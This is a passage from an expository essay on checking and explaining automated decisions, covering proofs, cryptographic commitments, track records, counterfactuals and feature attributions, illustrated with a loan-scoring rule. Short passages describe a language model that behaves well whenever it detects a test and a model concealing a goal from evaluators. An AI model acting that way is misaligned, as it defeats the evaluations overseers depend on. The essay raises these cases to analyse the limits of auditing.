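
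People often find it hard to say what they want proved about software. Suppose a company asks for a proof that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list has this property. The company also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. No proof checker would detect the omission, because the proof is valid.

Even a sensible property covers only part of what people care about. Suppose the company proves that single-threaded programs built from one of its libraries cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This guarantee covers more inputs than anyone could test one by one. But it doesn't cover multithreaded programs, longer inputs, or faults other than memory errors, so a scoring program could satisfy the property and still refuse the wrong people.

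If a model writes the program, the property and the proof, the checker confirms only that the proof is valid. A human can help most by writing the property, or at least reading it closely. The property usually takes a page or less, while the proof may run to thousands of pages.

Useful properties of a lender's points table are easy to write down. For example, a higher income should never lower the score if everything else stays the same. Most of the properties that would be useful for a chatbot are harder to specify. Nobody has found a formula for "does not mislead the user", so a kernel cannot check whether a chatbot meets that requirement.

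### Sealing a rule in advance

A proof about a program doesn't show whether the bank ran that program on an applicant's file. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) address this gap in *Accountable Algorithms*. They want people to be able to verify what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an authority applied the same rule to everyone and fixed it before seeing whom it would affect. One of their examples is the US diversity visa lottery, where a losing applicant can't tell from the result whether the draw was fair.

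Their proposal combines two tools from cryptography. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Let r be the text of the lender's rule, k a long random number that the lender keeps secret, and H a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. Before accepting applications, the lender publishes

c = H(r, k)

The string c doesn't reveal the rule, because nobody else has k, but it does commit the lender to that rule. To substitute a different rule later, the lender would have to find another rule and number that give the same c, and cryptographers design hash functions to make this practically impossible. If a court orders the lender to hand over r and k, anyone can recompute c and check whether it matches.

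The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers give him strong evidence that the colours differ without telling him which colour either ball is.

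Modern versions do this for calculations, usually in a single message. The lender can prove that it has a rule r and a number k that give the published string c, and that applying r to this application gives a refusal. The applicant's lawyer checks the proof with a standard program, without seeing the rule.

In CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a commitment and a proof would have let the agency keep its formula secret and still show which score that formula gave her. If the agency had been unable to produce such a proof for the refusal, she would have known something was wrong.

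The applicant has to trust both the cryptography and the file, because a lender can prove that it applied its rule correctly to a record that includes somebody else's missed payments. The rule may also be unfair. Kroll and colleagues' method can guarantee that a lender applies one policy to everybody, but a policy of refusing the whole northern district would pass. If the rule r is a neural network, the proof confirms that this network produced the refusal but doesn't explain why.

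The other obstacle for large models is that proving a calculation takes far more work than performing it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a proof for a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes and took just under 15 minutes to produce, compared with seconds or less for the run itself. Methods and hardware have probably improved since 2024, but the largest models are also much bigger than the one tested. A bank could spend 15 minutes on a proof for a disputed mortgage, or for each decision in a random sample, but a chatbot operator could not do so for every reply.

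### Relying on a record

A doctor who uses the skin classifier usually has no proof, but she may have evidence that the program tends to be right. Computational reliabilism is the philosophical defence of relying on such evidence. According to Durán, it holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. Past success is only part of the evidence, because reliability concerns how the algorithm would do across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet.

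The evidence comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, of which there are three kinds:

- **Technical performance.** Developers compare outputs with known results, for instance a predicted course of disease with the records of earlier patients. Past failures count too. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses after its makers had tested its software poorly.
- **Scientific practice.** Experts help to design the algorithm, and it builds on accepted concepts and theories in its field.
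- **Social scrutiny.** Other researchers test the outputs, argue about them and try to replicate them.

Durán's main example of the third kind is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The team that proposed it largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory tests supported using the drug under narrower conditions. The debate was about what the drug does in the body, so the critics could correct the system's proposal without retracing how the system found it.

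A face classifier shows why Durán thinks accuracy is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals". The network had a 95.4% chance of ranking a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal, which Durán misreads as classifying about 95% of faces correctly. The result looks impressive on either reading. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs.

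Durán argues that the network still gives nobody a reason to believe that a given person is a criminal. Crime is a legal and social category, and nothing in the network connects facial features to any accepted theory of why people break the law. The network does well on some of the technical indicators but fails on the scientific ones.

The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West suggested a simpler explanation in their case study *Criminal Machine Learning*, which is that the network may have learned to detect smiles. In the sample photographs that Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals seem to be smiling slightly and the criminals are not. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, since a difference in smiles would be a real pattern too.

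This example supports Durán's rejection of raw accuracy, but it suggests that his theory depends more on transparency than he claims. Bergstrom and West got their explanation by asking what the network was responding to. The second kind of indicator also depends on whether an algorithm implements sound scientific concepts. Developers can say whether a program written by hand does this, but it is hard to tell for a neural network trained on photographs without looking inside it or testing which features affect its output.

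Critics can also ask who collected the record. Durán admits that developers can easily manufacture high accuracy by choosing convenient data and tuning the settings. When a vendor selects the test cases, runs the tests and reports the score, the record comes from the same source as the system. An auditor should want test cases that the vendor has never seen, supplied by someone who gains nothing from a good result.

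Even an honest record covers only the conditions it comes from. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. Durán contrasts its success in the United States with its difficulties in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' judgments. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. This raises an old objection to reliabilism, which Conee and Feldman (1998) call the generality problem. Every case belongs to many groups, and the success rate depends on which group we choose. Suppose the skin classifier is right for 873 of 900 patients with light skin and 77 of 100 patients with dark skin. It is right 95% of the time overall, but the relevant figure for a doctor with a dark-skinned patient is 77%.

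Relying on a system can also change the conditions that made it accurate. Durán describes a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, apparently because the data reflected the care that such patients received. If a hospital had used the rating to send them home, they would have lost the care that made it accurate.

Even when conditions stay the same, an auditor needs many cases to show that errors are rare. If a system makes an error in 1% of cases, the chance that it gets through 300 independent cases without one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 error-free cases are good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 consecutive error-free cases. An auditor could collect that many for a spam filter,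 but not for decisions about organ transplants.

Deliberate faults are worse because they don't occur at random. Thompson's compiler translated every program correctly except two, so someone who tested it on a million ordinary programs would have found an excellent record and no sign of the back door. A language model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would also build up a good record, which is why the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 should worry anyone who relies on such a record.

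Reliability also doesn't settle what people may do with an output. Durán and Jongsma accept this in their article on medical AI, which holds that a doctor needs justified belief in a result to act on it, but that this isn't enough because the patient's values matter too. The problem is sharper for the face classifier, since the police would have no right to arrest someone for the distance between her eyes even if the classifier could predict convictions. CK's complaint is similar, because even if the agency had shown that its scores were right for 95 people out of 100, she wouldn't have known whether she was one of the other five, or what to contest.

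### What each check leaves on trust

| Check | What people no longer have to take on trust | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double compilation | That the executable does what its source prescribes | The source's contents, the hardware, and the separate origin of the second compiler |
| Proof checker | Whatever found the proof | The checker, the axioms, and the choice of statement |
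| Commitment and zero-knowledge proof | The lender's word that it applied a rule it had fixed in advance | The cryptography, the data in the file, and the fairness of the rule |
| Track record | The developer's explanation of how the system works | Whoever collected the record, and the similarity of new cases to old ones |

The first three checks require much less trust than the fourth, but they need an exact question. Double compilation needs source text that people can compare with the executable, and a neural network's parameters have no such source. A proof checker needs a property that somebody can write down, and a zero-knowledge proof needs a fixed rule. A track record needs only a way to tell afterwards whether the system was right, so people use it for nearly everything else.

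Some questions can't be settled by any of the four checks. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model has a goal that it conceals. Nobody can state this as a formal property or find the goal by reading the parameters, and a model that concealed it successfully would also have a clean record. The regulator has to rely on experiments, such as changing the model's internal states, with people and tools that the developer did not supply. The results can be strong evidence, but they are less conclusive than a proof that a kernel has accepted.

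A bank that uses a language model for credit decisions is in a better position, because it can address each part of the problem separately. It can publish a commitment to the exact version of the model, so that nobody can swap it after a complaint. It can then prove that this version produced a sample of decisions chosen by the regulator. The regulator can keep the record of how borrowers from different districts fare. None of this confirms that the reasons in an applicant's letter are the real ones, but her lawyer can test them by having the bank change the facts named in the letter and run the same model again.

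## Choosing a partial explanation that serves the purpose

The lawyer can test the bank's letter because its reasons imply what would have happened if the facts had been different. A counterfactual explanation states directly what would have had to be different for the decision to change. It leaves out almost everything about how the system works, yet the Court of Justice suggested that such an explanation might satisfy CK's right to an explanation.

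### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this rule, counting money in thousands of pounds:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 10 × years at current address

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £8,000 and has lived at her address for two years. She scores 60 − 24 + 20 = 56, so the lender refuses her.

She is four points short. Each £1,000 of income adds two points, so she would have passed with an income of £32,000. Each £1,000 of debt subtracts three points, so a debt of £6,666 or less would also have been enough. She would also have passed if she had applied about five months later, when she would have been at her address for 2.4 years.

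Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people explanations of this kind and described how software can find them. They look for the smallest change to a person's data that produces the desired result. If x is her real data, x′ an altered version, f(x′) the score of the altered version and y′ the target score, the software looks for the x′ that minimises

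λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The left-hand term penalises missing the target, and d penalises large changes to the data. The number λ sets how much a miss matters. The software raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

The result depends on how d measures distance. A change of one year and a change of £1,000 aren't comparable, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by a measure of how much that fact varies among applicants, and add up the results. They use the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the applicants' distances from the median value. Suppose it is £10,000 for income, £4,000 for debt and one year for time at an address. The extra £2,000 of income then counts as 2/10 = 0.2, the reduction in debt as 1.33/4 = 0.33, and the extra months as 0.4/1 = 0.4. An income of £32,000 is therefore the closest alternative. With λ at 0.01, the software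 would return an income of £30,750, which scores only 57.5. With λ at 1, it would return £31,988, which scores 59.98.

Minimising this distance also tends to change only a few facts. If the lender used the unscaled sum of squared changes instead, the closest alternative would be £71 more income, £106 less debt and about four more months at her address. That explanation would also be true, but few people would find it useful.

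The applicant doesn't need to see the rule to use such an explanation, and the search works much the same way if f is a neural network. But the explanation assumes that everything else stays the same. If she reaches £32,000 by taking a job in another city, her time at her address goes back to zero and her score falls to 40. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the facts as independent. They suggest that a lender could work out the effect of changing several facts at once, such as income and career.

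### A penalty for somebody else's postcode

Now suppose the rule also takes 15 points from everyone who lives in one postcode, and the lender doesn't disclose this. Our applicant lives elsewhere, so she still scores 56, an income of £32,000 would still have got her the loan, and the explanation is still true. Unless she plans to move to that postcode, she loses nothing by not knowing about the penalty. But a regulator looking for discrimination could read her letter and a thousand others like it without finding out about the penalty.

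Letters to people inside the postcode might not reveal it either. An applicant there with the same income, debt and time at her address scores 41. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have passed with an income of £39,500. Living elsewhere would have raised her score only to 56, so the lender can't truthfully tell her that she would have passed there.

Wachter and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes would have given each student an average predicted grade. In their examples, the answers for Black students included changing their race to white, while the answers for white students didn't change race. If a counterfactual has to change someone's race, that is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but a counterfactual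 that leaves race alone is no evidence that race didn't matter. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are probably better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

### A procedure for choosing

The same explanation can therefore serve one reader and fail another. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, recommend that designers ask who needs an explanation, what it should explain, and how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions. The postcode penalty suggests that designers should also ask which errors a particular reader can't afford. That gives a procedure with five steps:

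1. Name the goal.
2. Name the errors that would defeat it.
3. Choose a kind of account that can meet the goal without those errors.
4. Test the account on cases where those errors would show.
5. State what the account leaves out and what produced it.

For the loan, two readers would get quite different accounts:

| Step | Applicant who wants to reapply | Regulator looking for discrimination |
|---|---|---|
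| Goal | To get the loan next time | To find out whether the rule treats districts differently |
| Error that would defeat it | The suggested change would not have led to approval | The account omits a factor that affects other people |
| Kind of account | Counterfactuals for facts she can change | A list of all inputs, with results for many applicants |
| Test | Rerun the rule on her file with an income of £32,000 | Rerun the rule on pairs of files that differ only in postcode |
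| Statement of limits | The rule has other inputs, which did not lower her score | Which inputs and districts the tests covered |

The fourth step needs the most thought. Suppose the regulator changes only the postcode in our applicant's file and sees only whether the lender approves. Her score drops from 56 to 41, but she is refused both times. An otherwise identical applicant who earns £50,000 drops from 96 to 81 and is approved both times. The 15-point penalty changes the verdict only for people who would otherwise score at least 60 but less than 75. An applicant who earns £35,000, for example, drops from 66 to 51 and is refused instead of approved. A regulator who tests a handful of files could easily miss that range. Asking for the scores would be better, because a single pair of files would then reveal the penalty, provided the regulator tries the right postcode. To find it, the regulator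 can test every postcode or compare refusal rates across districts.

Dhar and colleagues list counterfactuals among the methods that suit both validators and the people subject to decisions. That seems right for an auditor who generates counterfactuals in bulk for people in every district, but not for one who reads only those the lender sent out.

The fifth step can be short. The lender could write, "The rule also uses your postcode, which did not lower your score. A search program found these figures, and we confirmed them by running the rule again." This statement would also have alerted the regulator. The rerun matters more than the search program because it works equally well whether a program, a loan officer or the bank's own language model came up with £32,000. But somebody has to check that the lender reran the rule it really uses, and a sealed commitment to that rule would help.

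### Points for and against

Lenders can also explain a decision with a feature attribution, which gives each fact a number for its contribution to the result. In our example, suppose the average applicant earns £35,000, owes £6,000 and has spent four years at the same address. The average score is then 70 − 18 + 40 = 92, and our applicant is 36 points below it. Her lower income accounts for 10 of those points, her higher debt for 6 and her shorter time at her address for 20. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, would give these figures for this rule.

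But the lender could compare her with refused applicants instead. Suppose they average £28,000 in income, £9,000 in debt and one year at their address, which gives an average score of 39. She scores 17 points more than that, and her income, debt and time at her address now all count in her favour. Both calculations are correct, but whether her income counts against her depends on the comparison group, and she may never be told which one the lender used.

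Because the rule here is a simple sum, she could work out from the attributions how each fact affects her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can fail badly for more complicated models. The theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients (another popular method), and any other method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between this case's result and the comparison group's average, as −10, −6 and −20 add up to −36. Second, if a model just adds up separate contributions from each fact, the attribution for a fact must be the same as if the method had considered that fact alone.

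Suppose two lenders award points for income along a curve instead of a straight line. Both give 60 points for an income of £30,000, and both give 70 points on average across the comparison group. The attribution for our applicant's income is therefore −10 at both. But at £32,000 one lender gives more than 60 points and the other gives fewer, with differences at other incomes keeping both averages at 70. She can't tell from the attribution which lender she is dealing with, so she doesn't know whether earning more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Somebody who relies only on the attribution has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

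A worst-case theorem doesn't show how real models behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tables of data, including one of credit applications, and three sets of images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in accuracy in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only how the model behaves near the case being explained sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

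They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, an examiner might want to know whether changing any of ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Running that many queries is easy for a credit-scoring program but would be expensive for a large language model.

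### When the explainer has something to lose

A company that builds a program for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand its results. But when a lender explains why it refused a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that explanations produced after the fact by a separate algorithm are useful in cooperative situations but pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones.

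Their main reason is that the explainer has too much choice over which explanation to give. Our lender can truthfully tell the applicant to earn £32,000, to reduce her debt to £6,666, to wait five months, or to earn £31,000 and owe £7,333. If it wants to discourage her from reapplying, it can mention only the income, which may be the hardest to change. Real systems offer far more options. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations per person for a common type of opaque model. When they applied four attribution methods to the same decision about the same person, the results differed markedly.

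The lender can also choose the model. Bordt and colleagues compared two models that had reached the same decision about a typical applicant, and fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. An outsider would find it hard to argue that the lender should have picked the other model. They conclude that a complicated model's decision has no unique true reason that could settle which explanation is correct. They advise an examiner who can query the system to ignore the lender's explanations and test the system's decisions instead.

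This is good advice for the regulator, and testing pairs of files with different postcodes is one way to follow it. It is less helpful to the applicant, who can't query the lender's system. Even without a unique reason, some explanations are better than others. If the lender tells her that £32,000 would have been enough when it wouldn't have been, the explanation is false, and rerunning the system once with that figure will show it.

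A true explanation can still be unhelpful, but the law could limit the lender's freedom to choose among true explanations. It could require the lender to state, for each fact, the smallest change that would be sufficient on its own, which would take three lines in our example. This won't work for every model. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found many counterfactuals that changed only one fact for a linear model, but none for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The applicant could also be allowed to decide which facts to vary. In *Mind the Gap!*, Keenan and Sokol (2023) mention simple systems that already let people customise counterfactuals this way.

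### Idealization or rationalization

LIME is probably the best-known method for explaining a single decision by an opaque model. If a neural network rejects a loan application, LIME makes many copies of the application with slightly different incomes, debts and other details, and runs each one through the network. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The applicant sees a chart of the factors that matter most in that formula.

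Critics, including Rudin, object that the formula doesn't work like the network and sometimes gives different answers. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), call such explanations rationalizations that leave people with only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts that the formula differs from the network in both respects, but denies that this makes it useless, because scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. They do interact, but students still learn something real about gases from the law. One explanation of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, but the model still shows how sharing can benefit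 bats in the long run.

Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. According to Fleisher, they make a model simple enough to follow, indicate that some factors make no real difference, and let people focus on the pattern that interests them. LIME's formulas can do all of this. For instance, when LIME leaves out most of a picture, the omission indicates that those parts hardly affected the result.

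The comparison works well for the applicant, because leaving out the postcode penalty simplifies the rule and the penalty didn't affect her score. For the regulator, the omission amounts to a false statement that postcodes don't matter. So the same simplification can be an idealization for one reader and a rationalization for another. Fleisher would probably accept this, since he defends LIME's focus on small changes by appealing to what the people concerned want to know. He also holds that a lender that owes someone a justification for a refusal must give the actual reason for it.

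Physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law stops being accurate, whereas an applicant who receives a chart usually doesn't know where its formula fails. The lender also has an interest in which explanation the applicant receives. Fleisher concedes that current methods often disagree with one another and that people can manipulate some of them. His argument shows that simplified explanations can give real understanding, but Bordt and colleagues can still be right that a lender has little reason to provide it.

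### Catching wrong decisions

Experiments can show whether simplified explanations help people notice mistakes. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three did.

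Bansal, Wu and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

A difference between the tasks may explain this. Anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf, so the students could check the explanation against what they already knew. An argument for a wrong answer to a test question can look much like an argument for the right one. A loan officer who reviews refusals is in a position closer to that of someone judging the test answers. If the note beside each refusal is "low income", it will look reasonable even when the postcode penalty caused the refusal. The officer would do better with the full calculation,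 or with the result for the same person in a different postcode.

### Explanation without transparency

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), the sociologist Elena Esposito questions whether explaining a system requires making it transparent. She draws on Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which people never share thoughts directly and each person makes sense of what others communicate in their own way. When we ask a colleague to explain a decision, she gives us a reformulation that helps us carry on the conversation, without giving us access to her neurons or thoughts. For Esposito, an explanation succeeds if the other person understands enough to respond, object or ask for more, and a machine could provide such explanations while remaining opaque.

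This suits the applicant, who can ask what would happen if she paid off some of her debt, get an answer, and ask about something else, all without seeing the rule. The complaint that explainable systems have to be less capable also doesn't apply to this kind of explanation, because it comes after the decision and doesn't constrain how the system reached it.

But a false explanation can also keep a conversation going. Keenan and Sokol, who develop Esposito's approach, warn that explanations from a separate model may mislead people. Esposito is right that an explanation can differ from the process it explains. The statement about £32,000 doesn't resemble the lender's formula, but it has to be true of that formula.

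### The same standard for people and machines

Esposito also objects to a double standard. People demand that algorithms reveal how they reached their conclusions, but accept descriptions and rationalizations from one another. Zerilli and colleagues similarly argue that human decisions are no more transparent than algorithmic ones, because people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

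Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. In a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

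Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts this evidence but argues that it leaves out what people do after giving a reason. If a loan officer tells an applicant that her income was too low, colleagues will expect the officer to apply the same standard to other applicants and will complain about inconsistency. That gives the officer a motive to make income matter from then on, even if it wasn't the real reason the first time. An explanation from a program like LIME doesn't change how the network it explains makes later decisions.

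Follow-up experiments support Peters. When people saw the same two faces again, they tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many adopted the opposite view without noticing and still held it a week later, especially those who had given reasons for it.

These results are only partly reassuring, because the reasons shaped what people chose later but were false when people gave them. Later consistency also doesn't help the applicant whom the officer refused for a reason other than the one given. Peters accepts that giving a reason can't change the past, and claims only that human explanations are sometimes more trustworthy. In 2022 he knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

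It is fair to expect more evidence from machines than from people, partly because that evidence is much easier to obtain. A regulator can run a lender's program on the same file a thousand times, changing one fact each time. A loan officer given the same test would remember the file, get tired and guess what the test was about.

Unlike its software, the lender can also commit to its explanation. For example, it could promise to approve the applicant if she came back within six months with an income of £32,000 and nothing else had changed for the worse. It would then have to keep its decisions consistent with its explanation, and giving her the wrong figure could cost it money.
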